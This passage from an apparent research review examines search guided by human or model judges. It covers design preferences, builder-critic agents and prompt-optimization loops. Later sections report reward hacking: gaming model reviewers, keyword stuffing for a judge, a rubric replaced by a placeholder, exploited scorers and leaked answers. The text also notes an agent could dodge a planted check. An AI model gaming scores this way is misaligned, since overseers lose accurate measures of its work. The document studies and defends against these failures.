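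Some candidates also take much longer to judge than a picture. People who tried to steer the evolution of programs in *EvoMaestro* (2026) felt overwhelmed by the code and scores on the screen and could not tell which strategies the programs were using or which were promising.

People can save effort by using an automatic score to guide the search and rating only the finalists themselves. In the earlier model with equal amounts of quality and random error, choosing the top scorer of 1,000 candidates gave a quality of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for an exact evaluator. If people instead reliably picked the best of the 20 highest scorers, the quality would be about 3.1, recovering most of the loss caused by the noisy score.

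This works less well after many rounds of evolution, because the 20 finalists may all descend from one parent whose automatic score was too high. People can then choose only among variants of that parent. Having people rate some candidates partway through the search would reveal the problem while other parents were still available.

Another saving comes from skipping comparisons whose result is predictable. Peng and colleagues use this idea to learn a new user's taste from eight comparisons. Their program treats the user as a mixture of the earlier participants, who all have equal weight at first. When the user gives answer c to pair x, the weight π(d) of each earlier participant d becomes

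π(d) × p(c | x, d) / Σ π(d′) × p(c | x, d′),

where p(c | x, d) is the probability that participant d would have given that answer, and the sum runs over all the earlier participants. Participants who would have agreed with the user gain weight. Before each question, the program works out which pair should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. If the 20 participants always answered consistently, a pair that split them ten to ten would provide one bit of information, enough to rule out half of them. A pair that split them 19 to 1 would provide only 0.29 bits on average.

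In practice, eight well-chosen questions raised the accuracy of the program's predictions only slightly, from 61.1% to 62.1%. Nearly all its accuracy came from preferences that the earlier participants shared.

### Fitting a formula to people's choices

Once people have compared enough pairs, a formula can imitate their choices and score any number of new designs. The usual one builds on the Bradley–Terry model from the tournaments. Instead of estimating a separate strength for every candidate, it calculates the strength from measurable features x₁, x₂ and so on:

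P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

D = w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + w₂(x₂(A) − x₂(B)) + …

Logistic regression finds the weights w₁, w₂, … that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.4 for each font size that a page uses and +5 for the share of the page left blank. Page A has three font sizes and is 40% blank, while page B has six and is 50% blank. Then

D = −0.4 × (3 − 6) + 5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7,

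and A should win about 67% of the time. Each page also has a score of its own, 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so the search can rank pages without comparing them in pairs.

Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve guide recommends this method, which it calls conjoint analysis, for subjective goals. The guide also tells customers to distil a language-model rubric into a fixed function before using it as the live score. That removes the noise and the delay, but the function will copy any consistent bias in the language model's grades. Fitting the function to an expert's choices avoids copying the model's bias.

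Even a function fitted to an expert's choices can fail on designs unlike those the expert saw. In the example, a page that is 95% blank and uses one font size scores 4.35, so the formula predicts that it would beat page A 97% of the time. If the expert compared only pages between 20% and 60% blank, the choices contain no evidence about emptier ones, and the formula extends the trend, giving this page the same wrong score every time.

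Google Cloud tells customers to validate custom estimators on data they did not use for fitting. That data has to include pages the search produced, because the formula is accurate for ordinary pages and will pass a test that contains only those. Google Cloud also notes that many users drive the search with a measurement that takes few resources and confirm the winners with one that takes more, which for a design could mean asking the expert again.

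In Zhu and colleagues' results, one fitted score transferred badly to graphic design. HPSv2.1 is a scoring model fitted to over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, mostly in the style of photographs. On pairs of graphic designs, it agreed with the majority of five designers only 54.3% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The model had far more data than most design teams could collect, but the data was about a different kind of image.

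A single score per design may also be too simple. Zhu and colleagues fitted models to their designers' choices between pairs of images. The best model that scored each image separately predicted the choice correctly 58.3% of the time, while one that looked at both images together reached 61.1%. The second model can account for differences that matter only for a particular pair, but it doesn't give each design a fixed score, so a search that used it would need a tournament.

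### How well models predict designers' choices

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge designs without any fitting. Zhu and colleagues tested six such models with open weights, along with HPSv2.1 and two other ready-made scorers. Peng and colleagues left a person's data out of the fitting and tested whether models could predict that person's choices.

| Evaluator | What it had to predict | Correct | Source |
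|---|---|---|---|
| Six vision-language judges | Majority choice of five designers | 50.9–53.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Three ready-made image scorers | Majority choice of five designers | 49.9–54.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Model fitted to the designers' choices | Majority choice of five designers | 61.1% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, shown eight of the person's choices | One person's choice | 56.8% | Peng and colleagues |
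| Model fitted to 19 other people's choices and the same eight | One person's choice | 62.1% | Peng and colleagues |

If a judge's scores and people's preferences are jointly normal, a judge that orders a fraction p of pairs correctly has a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)) with those preferences. At 54.3% correct, the correlation is about 0.13, and at 61.1% it is 0.34. Best-of-N selection would then achieve about 13% and 34% of the gain from an exact evaluator, by the rule used earlier for judges of charts. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since a majority of five is a noisy measure of what designers in general prefer.

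Zhu and colleagues compare their results with those of a single designer, who agreed with the majority of five designers 74.1% of the time. That figure is too high because the majority includes the designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 68.8% by the same measure. A fairer comparison can be calculated from the vote counts. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four of the five agreed on 36.1%, and the rest split three to two. On average, two designers agreed about 58% of the time, and one designer matched the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

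By that standard, the fitted model predicts a panel's choice about as well as another designer would. But it was right on only 65.3% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, so it often gets wrong the choices that are obvious to people. Its overall accuracy is also the best of several versions tried on the same validation data, so it is probably a little high.

The strongest recent models do better than the small ones in Zhu and colleagues' test, though the studies used different measures. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate web pages on eight aspects of design. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and professional designers' average ratings was between 0.50 and 0.57. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's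 kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa with the majority human vote was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for the newer GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between experts. GPT-5.4 was too favourable, with a false-positive rate of 43%.

A search needs a judge that can detect small changes, and correlation across very different pages does not measure this ability. Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or typography, and had two models score them again. Qwen3.8-Max gave 86.4% of the damaged pages the same overall score as the clean originals, but when it saw both versions together, it identified the damaged one about 80% of the time. For this model, comparing a child with its parent would guide a search much better than scoring each page separately. Even the best model in the study correctly named and located every fault in only 24.7% of cases.

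### One agent builds and another criticises

Many current systems for interface design pair an agent that builds a page with an agent that criticises it. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes one in detail in an engineering post for Anthropic. The builder, a Claude model, writes a working web page. The critic, also Claude, opens the page in a browser, clicks through it, takes screenshots and scores it on four criteria:

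- design quality, meaning whether the colours, type and layout form a coherent whole
- originality, with penalties for stock components and clichés of AI design such as purple gradients on white cards
- craft, including spacing and contrast
- functionality, or whether a user can find the main actions and complete a task

The critic then writes a detailed review, and the builder either refines the page or tries a completely different style. Rajasekaran ran between 5 and 15 rounds per page, which took up to four hours. He needed separate agents because the builder praised its own mediocre designs. The critic was also lenient at first, but it was easier to make stricter. Rajasekaran gave it scored examples so that its judgements would match his own.

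The critic's scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Rajasekaran generally found the later pages better, but he regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The pages also tended to become more complicated as the builder responded to criticism. Both patterns could mean the search had started to overoptimize, but he gives no counts, and a person's preferences can vary by chance. The first page of a run was already noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from better instructions rather than from search.

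The design experiment had no outside assessment. Rajasekaran wrote the criteria, trained the critic on his own taste and judged the results, knowing which round each page came from. His opinion counts if the goal is to please him, but it is weak evidence that other people would prefer the pages. His account of whole applications is stronger evidence, because anyone can check whether a program works. When he asked for a tool for making video games, a single agent produced one whose game did not respond to the player's input. A larger system with a planner and a critic cost more than 20 times as much, and its game was playable but had bugs. This was a single example, and the larger system also used far more computing.

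Deng and colleagues tested whether revising helps on a much larger set of pages, but without a separate critic. They gave seven models a coding tool that let them edit their pages repeatedly. Compared with writing each page in one attempt, average scores rose for three models and fell for four, and most of the changes were below 0.1 on a five-point scale. The scores came from GPT-5.4, with a correction based on designers' ratings of other pages. Designers did not rate the new pages, and a judge that fails to detect damaged spacing might also fail to detect an improvement.

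The same study has clearer evidence on the value of criticism, because programs could check whether a model had repaired a known fault. Giving Kimi K3 its own diagnosis of the fault raised its repair success rate by 17.2 percentage points when the diagnosis was correct and lowered it by 17.5 points when it was wrong. A critic that is wrong half the time can therefore do as much harm as good.

*UXBench* (2026) measures a critique by how much it helps to repair a web page. Six people with experience in interface design or front-end work rated the repaired pages without knowing which model had written the critique. GPT-5.4's critiques came first in both the human and automatic rankings, but the two rankings ordered several models in the middle differently. The automatic scores were good enough to separate strong critics from weak ones, but not to decide between close competitors, and most candidates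 late in a search are close competitors.

### How steady the human standard is

People often disagree about design. In Peng and colleagues' data, two people preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time. *DesignPref* (2025), an earlier report on the same judgments, describes the participants as trained designers, although some were students who had taken only an introductory course. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and was 54% to 57% for login screens, media players and some other types. Human judgments therefore give a search a much clearer target for forms than for media players.

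More raters make a vote more reliable. If 60% of users would prefer design A, a panel of five has a 68% chance of choosing it, and a panel of 21 has an 83% chance. But the larger panel costs four times as much, and even a perfect vote would leave 40% of users with the design they like less.

People also use rating scales differently. Peng and colleagues let participants say that one screen was "better" or "much better". One participant chose "better" 6% of the time and another 99.5%. Averaging such answers gives more influence to people who use strong words. Zhu and colleagues found that when designers marked images for major departures from the instructions, some marked 3% of the images and others up to 26%.

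In each of Zhu and colleagues' two panels, one designer disagreed with the others more than anyone else did. Giving that designer less weight would make the votes more consistent. But it would also mean choosing whose taste the search should aim for, and no measure of agreement can justify that choice.

Raters' standards can change during a run as they tire. In Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, people who repeatedly chose between simulated creatures became noticeably tired. A tired rater may choose faster and so rely more on what is visible at a glance. Peng and colleagues partially checked whether people's choices stay the same by showing 13 participants their earlier choices on divisive pairs and asking them to explain each one. The participants kept 92.7% of the choices, but this probably overstates how consistent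 they would be if they hadn't been shown their earlier choices.

Votes also depend on what raters can see, and a screenshot does not show whether an interface's buttons work. Rajasekaran found that applications from earlier versions of his system often looked impressive but turned out to have bugs when he used them. A search that relied on votes about screenshots would have rewarded these applications despite their bugs. When participants in Peng and colleagues' study explained their choices, some consistently put readability first and others visual polish, so which of the two a search improves can depend on who is on the panel.

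Length creates a similar difficulty for prose. Suppose readers choose the longer of two equally good stories 60% of the time. A logistic model fitted to their votes will give the extra length a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a search can keep raising the score by adding text. The searcher can include length as a feature when fitting the model and then leave it out of the score, but this removes any real benefit of length, such as a fuller plot, along with the bias toward longer text. Separating the two requires readers to compare versions of the same story that differ only in padding.

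### Average taste and the loss of variety

A score that averages people's tastes can lead to a design that nobody likes best. Let x describe the colour theme of a page, from −1 for very dark to 1 for very light. Half of the users want x = 1 and rate a page −(x − 1)², while the other half want x = −1 and rate it −(x + 1)². The average rating is

−(x² + 1),

which is highest at x = 0, a medium grey. Everyone then gives the page a rating of −1, although two separate pages could have given everyone a 0. Secretan and colleagues describe this problem in earlier systems that pooled many users' votes, where conflicting preferences led to mediocre results. Picbreeder avoided it because each user followed a separate branch, and an image needed to interest only one person to survive.

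How often tastes split this way is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers shared one weak order of preference and did not belong to opposing camps, because the majority rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. That test can detect three or more camps, but with only two, the majority follows the larger camp and no circle appears. The designers agreed slightly more often than chance, so any camps cannot have been complete opposites. Peng and colleagues found lasting differences between people. Those who stressed readability on one set of screens tended to do so on another, with a correlation of 0.92, and the correlation for preferring simple or more complete interfaces was 0.84. These figures come from only about 13 people.

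The participants in Peng and colleagues' study still shared some taste. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the 20 participants about 70% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the majority includes that individual's own vote. A formula that captured average taste perfectly would therefore predict individual choices considerably better than the fitted model, which was right 62.1% of the time.

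Selection also reduces variety within a run. Miyazaki and colleagues evolved populations of 30 soft-bodied creatures for 50 generations. A small vision-language model chose the parents by comparing two creatures at a time and picking the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or in some other specified way. In the last generation, two creatures differed at an average of 33.9 positions in their genetic code when parents were drawn at random, but at fewer than 20 when the model chose them, whichever word it used. Any consistent selection narrows a population, so this does not show that the model reduced variety more than a person would have. But the model also selected for similar traits under different words, as populations selected for moving weirdly and for moving dynamically both tended to produce large, expanding bodies.

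The model picked the final creatures over the first ones for every word, but this is not an independent assessment because the model had also selected the final creatures' parents. People ran the selection themselves for some of the words. Their individual choices only partly matched the model's, but the creatures they ended up with showed similar tendencies.

The wording of the criteria can also narrow the range of designs a builder-and-critic loop produces. Rajasekaran's criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", and the pages converged on a particular look. Both agents had read the criteria, so the phrase influenced both what the builder proposed and what the critic rewarded. In the tenth round of another run, the builder replaced a polished dark page for a Dutch art museum with a gallery of three-dimensional rooms. Letting the builder start again in a new style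 can therefore restore some variety, though a score that favours safe designs would discard most such attempts.

Choosing a different winner for each user avoids relying on an average taste. Peng and colleagues tested this with 12 new people, who each described their preferences in writing and answered eight comparisons. For each of 20 new screens, a language model generated 16 candidates from the written description. The fitted preference model picked one, and a multimodal judge that had read the description picked another. The participants then compared these picks and screens produced without such selection, not knowing which method had produced each.

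The fitted model's choices won 60.4% of their comparisons, against 50.9% for the judge's choices, 47.5% for screens based on the description alone and 41.3% for screens made without any information about the user. Participants judged new screens after the selection was over, so this is an outside assessment. It covers only one round of choosing from 16 candidates, so it does not show whether the fitted model would work as well in a long search. The study also did not test a version of the fitted model that gave all earlier participants equal weight, so much of the advantage could come from fitting the score to human choices in general, and only a little from fitting it to each user.

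## Drift and empty optimization in running systems, and what limits them

Choosing once among 16 screens puts little pressure on a score. Many running systems instead revise one essay, prompt or program repeatedly, and a language model judges after each round whether it has improved. Several groups have run such loops and then measured the results by other means. They found that the work had really improved in some cases but not in others.

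### Essays revised for a model judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on 23 college application essays. Two copies of a language model served as author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade and wrote advice, and the author then revised the essay. Afterwards, three people graded each version by the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

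With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's grades rose well above the human ones, and the human grades fell in the last round. The human grades rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they stopped rising after the first revision or declined towards the end. With GPT-4, the judge graded too high in the middle rounds, but the human grades were rising by the last rounds.

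Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model, but another of their results suggests a different cause. A fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave grades close to the human ones. So the essays themselves did not mislead the model. The judge's standards had loosened during the conversation, which can be avoided by starting a new judge for every grade.

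### Wrong answers that several judges accept

A fresh judge is not always enough. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small open models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote four answers, judged them without seeing the correct one, and learned to prefer answers like those it had accepted. The judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%. But the share of answers that matched the known solutions, which the judge never saw, was about 21% before training and 20% after, so the optimization was empty.

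Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the models from writing out their reasoning. If a fraction a of the answers is correct, the judge's pass rate can exceed a by at most 1 − a, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. When the model could write out its reasoning and 84% of its answers were correct before training, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 percentage points. The risk is greatest on problems that the writer usually gets wrong, which are also the ones for which people most want a search.

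Selection without any training had the same effect. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, let a judge pick one, and ran hidden tests on the pick. The share of picks that the judge passed exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 percentage points with one candidate and by 59 with 16. The share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

A panel of judges did not solve the problem. In the mildest of three runs, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of wrong mathematics answers before training and 55% after. In a repeat with a different writer, three of five training runs showed inflated scores, so one clean run is weak evidence that a setup is safe.

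When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the result. This helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 points to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which an essay or a research idea doesn't have.

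### Papers revised for a model reviewer

Authors can ask a language model to review a paper and keep revising until the score improves. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) simulated ten rounds of this on 984 conference submissions, with one open model as both reviewer and editor. In a setting that allowed only superficial edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one.

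The edits raised scores, but by much less than the 36% suggests, because the reviewer's scores are noisy. When Hatzel and colleagues had the model review the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. Allowing the editor to invent results produced no significant gain over all the papers, perhaps because it rarely invented any or because its additions contradicted the rest of the text. No person reviewed the edited papers, and some of the clearer wording may have been a real improvement.

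*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that after a single rewrite, scores rose far more often than they fell across 60 papers and three reviewer models. Its analysis of the edits attributes the increases to gaming, since most of the more substantial additions were interpretations that the experiments did not support. Hatzel and colleagues used an editing prompt based on the one in that paper, but without the instructions for deeper changes, and saw no significant effect.

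Systems that can run new analyses have more room for real improvement. *HLER* (2026) describes one for empirical economics. Across 12 runs, the average draft score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3. The reviewer that guided the revisions also gave these scores, so they are not an independent assessment.

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revised 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds by changing the code, running experiments and rewriting the text. One reviewer guided the revisions and saw each version afresh. A second reviewer scored the papers but never influenced the revisions. On average, the first reviewer scored each paper's best revision 1.16 points higher than the original, and the second scored it 0.65 points higher.

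Both figures are somewhat too high because they use the best revision of each paper. If five revisions are equally good and a reviewer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will exceed the average by about 0.35 points. The outside reviewer was also a language model, so it could share the first one's preferences. Still, their agreement makes it less likely that the whole gain came from one reviewer's quirks.

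The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. Part of that difference comes from the instructions, which told the system to leave the paper's central contribution unchanged. A search allowed to replace the idea could do better on novelty, but it would need a way to measure novelty.

Repeated revision can also leave a reviewer's bias intact. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers about limitations and risks kept relatively low scores after six rounds of revision, although conference reviewers had accepted several of them. A search that selected on those scores would drift away from these topics.

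### Wahi's field report

The most detailed account of such failures in working systems is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* by Vansh Wahi (2026), an AI research engineer. It describes several months of running loops that improve prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and rating code. In each loop, a language model rewrites a prompt, and the system tries the new version on a set of test cases and uses the score to decide whether to keep it.

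The report covers one author's systems, built on one family of models. Its ten test sets have between 9 and 100 cases each, and most have fewer than 20. Wahi ran most measurements only once. The report is good evidence that these failures occur, but not good evidence of how often they occur.

In one case, the optimizer detected that the judge of an agent's reasoning favoured certain terms. It rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

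The original 23.1% may have been too low. Wahi describes the same kind of judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the later passes could therefore be sound explanations that the judge would previously have rejected, but the agent had not become any better at finding defects. The judge's own score made the empty gain look like a success, and only a separate measure of precision exposed it, so any remedy for this failure needs such a measure.

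### Mechanical checks and their record

Another loop was tuning a judge of code quality to match reference ratings from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the required scores, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing score. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the loop adopted the placeholder. A person discovered this in an audit.

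Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, separates the power to propose a change from the power to apply it. One model diagnoses the failed cases, a second drafts a small change, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or edit the prompt. Before the Teacher sees a draft, ordinary code checks that

- it adds no more examples than the limit allows
- it makes no more edits than the limit allows
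- it contains no instruction to read files or run commands
- the prompt can still be parsed and asks for the same output format.

A draft that fails any check goes back for revision, and the Teacher cannot overrule the rejection. If the draft passes and the Teacher approves it, the coordinating agent applies it and runs the training cases again. It keeps the change if

R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt),

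where R is the share of training cases passed. The rule accepts ties, so it can also keep a deletion that only harms cases missing from the training set.

PROCTOR logged 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds. Six involved changes that passed the code checks and that the Teacher approved, but that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three drafts contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. Two added too many examples, apparently because the drafting model's instructions allowed more than the code did.

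The other two entries are the placeholder incident and a case of leaked answers. Wahi counts the placeholder as a rejection, although the loop had adopted that prompt before a person noticed. The log shows that the checks stopped some bad changes, but without comparison runs that left them out, it doesn't show how much the checks improved the final prompts.

Google Cloud recommends similar checks for AlphaEvolve. It advises users to keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see, run each program twice on the same input to catch random output, and suspect a hard-coded answer if a program finishes in microseconds.

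Limits on the size of a change protect less than they seem to. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

### A wrong label

Optimization can make an agent worse if the reference answers are wrong, even when the code is correct and the judge is faithful. One of Wahi's data pipelines turned human reviewers' comments into labels, and marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular phrase was missing from the record. It therefore labelled an agreement compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

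PROCTOR's code checks do not examine labels, and the deletion could also raise the score on held-out cases from the same pipeline. A person could still notice it, because a prompt is readable text and the removed lines are easy to list. Requiring human approval for every deleted rule is an obvious safeguard, though the report contains no test of it.

### Held-out cases

An optimizer can also overfit a prompt to its training cases. PROCTOR holds out some cases from the start and never shows them to the models that write and review changes. After each round, it records only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases, and it warns if the training pass rate rises while the held-out rate does not.

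On the largest set, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points (nine cases) on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalization. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the two additional held-out passes are encouraging but could still be luck.

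Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a much larger held-out set in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They evolved the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, and language-model judges supplied most of the score. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select the best prompt, and by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. The gain was also smaller on the new topics in two repeats.

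Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of copied training questions with their answers, but Lumer and colleagues found that the copied answers did not improve its score. Even on the questions they came from, the winning prompt gained only 0.090. The winner's curse is a more likely cause of the difference, because the search chose the best of several prompts using 24 noisy scores.

Testing on held-out cases detects memorization and lucky selection but not a judge's mistaken preferences, because a prompt full of terms the judge favours will also score well on new cases graded by the same judge. Wahi's gain of 10.5 points has this weakness, since a language model decided whether each answer passed. Lumer and colleagues partly addressed it by rescoring 12 tasks with a judge from another company. The gain was larger with this judge than with the original ones. One of the researchers also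 checked 48 citations by hand and agreed with the original judge about factual support in 80% of the cases that could be compared.

### Cases that nobody should pass

In some of Wahi's early runs, agents had access to stored answers and achieved perfect but meaningless scores. A mistake in one test case revealed this. Its expected answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which agents would not have concluded from an honest analysis of the contract.

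Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every test set. A score of 100% then triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. The method takes little work and doesn't require guessing how the answers might leak. However, the evidence for it is one accidental success, and an agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing the planted case. The method also doesn't protect against wrong labels or a judge that favors certain words.

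### Reasons before the score

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions over six rounds and measuring how often its ratings exactly matched the reference.

| Round | Change | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
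| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for event subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement. The last change kept the rubric's wording but reversed the order of the output, so that the judge gave its reasons before the score. A language model writes from left to right, so its written reasons can influence the score only if they come first.

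The improvement from round 5 to round 6 is a net gain of five code directories. If, for example, nine directories improved and four got worse, chance would produce a net gain that large about 13% of the time. Experts rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the experts supplied the other 39 reference ratings, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model.

In an earlier version of this calibration, agreement was 80% on a subset of 15 directories, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 are among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Overfitting is a plausible reason, but the labels also came from a different source, which may have contributed.

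A judge's better agreement on fixed examples may not carry over to a search. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test but usually trained worse writers. Making a judge stricter can also have drawbacks. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimized for a strict judge tended to overfit. They transferred less well to a lenient judge than prompts optimized for the lenient judge did to the strict one.

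### Does search beat independent sampling?

Even a real gain does not show that repeated revision was worth the compute it used. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, in which a model writes many candidates from the task description alone and the searcher keeps the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on five tasks where programs compute the scores, using 600 evolutionary runs across three search methods.

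An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt included earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing the two methods on the same number of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as much compute.

With the same token budget, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, including one where it did slightly worse. In the other three, it won by 23% to 28%. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good arrangement kept producing better ones on this problem, while on the other four tasks a new attempt was almost as useful as an edit.

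Evolution's margins over sampling would probably grow with a larger budget, because sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving.

Oved and colleagues also had to remove programs that exploited the scorers. On a scheduling task, evolution first appeared to do five times as well as sampling, but the winning program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Without such programs, evolution's advantage over sampling was 2%.

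The result may not carry over to searches with a language-model judge, because judging also uses tokens. If judging takes 100,000 tokens per candidate, an evolutionary candidate uses about 128,000 tokens in total and an independent one about 105,000. The same number of tokens then produces only 1.2 times as many independent candidates as evolutionary ones. Such heavy token use for judging seems realistic given Wahi's token count for one run, in which proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens and testing took about 45 million.

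When judging is expensive, independent sampling therefore loses most of its price advantage over evolution. But an evolved candidate also inherits whatever the judge overrated in its parent, which independent sampling avoids. Nobody has yet established which effect is larger by comparing the two methods at equal cost under the same judge.

Lumer and colleagues tried another baseline, a prompt that kept the general rules but not the copied answers. On 100 new tasks, it achieved a gain of 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two prompts was statistically significant on its own. The search had discovered the rules, so this result does not show that a person would have thought of them.

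### A long search that worked

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) ran a judge-guided search for 40 rounds and obtained large real gains. The candidates were programs that control a language model while it shops in a simulated online store. A shopping request might specify a rug's colour, size and maximum price. The store computes a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase fits the request, but the search had no access to this reward.

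Teng and colleagues first evolved a judge on clothing purchases with known rewards. The judge was a program that combined ordinary code with a call to a language model. They then froze it and used it to improve shopping programs on 500 requests for other kinds of goods. The table gives the true rewards, averaged over five runs that began with a simple program.

| Who scored the programs | Start | After 40 rounds | On new requests |
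|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The evolved judge | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The evolved judge mis-scored single purchases by about 0.18 on average, yet in all five runs it picked the program with the highest true reward. Averaging over 500 purchases removed nearly all the random error, and the recurring errors that remained were evidently too similar across programs to change which one scored highest.

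The task also nearly had an exact evaluator. When Teng and colleagues removed the language model from the evolved judge and kept only its code, the predictions became slightly more accurate. Much of the judge had become an ordinary program for comparing a purchase with a request. The judge's success is therefore weak evidence that 40 rounds would improve an essay or a research proposal.

### Conditions for a useful run

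Four conditions distinguish the more successful runs from the empty ones, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| An outside assessment | It detects empty gains | Using it to stop or redirect a run gives better results |
| Checkable sub-requirements | Feedback on separate requirements transfers better than a single score | The gain depends on how exactly each requirement can be checked |
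| Few rounds | Human grades for essays fell late in a run, but a 40-round shopping search succeeded | A short limit is safer when nobody measures quality during the run |
| A judge that sees consequences | Systems with access to results have made real gains | Access to the results caused those gains |

Outside assessment has the strongest support as a way to detect these problems. Human graders revealed the inflated essay grades, comparison with known answers revealed the convincing mathematics errors, and a separate measure of precision revealed Wahi's vocabulary trick. The assessment must use a different judge from the search as well as different cases. It also loses its independence with repeated use in choosing between candidates.

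Lumer and colleagues tested whether an optimizer does better when it receives a separate result for each requirement. One version received separate results for whether each citation's link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Another received only a total score. On 120 tasks about new topics, the first version gained 0.075 and the second lost 0.021. Scoring everything three times and averaging did not increase the gain. Each version was run only twice, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

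Teng and colleagues also got higher rewards when their judge supplied written diagnoses as well as scores, and feedback on individual requirements accounted for part of the gain Zhao and colleagues reported for MADE. In all three cases, the optimizer received feedback on what to repair. None of these experiments varied how reliably the feedback could be checked while keeping its level of detail constant, so including "checkable" in this condition is an inference.

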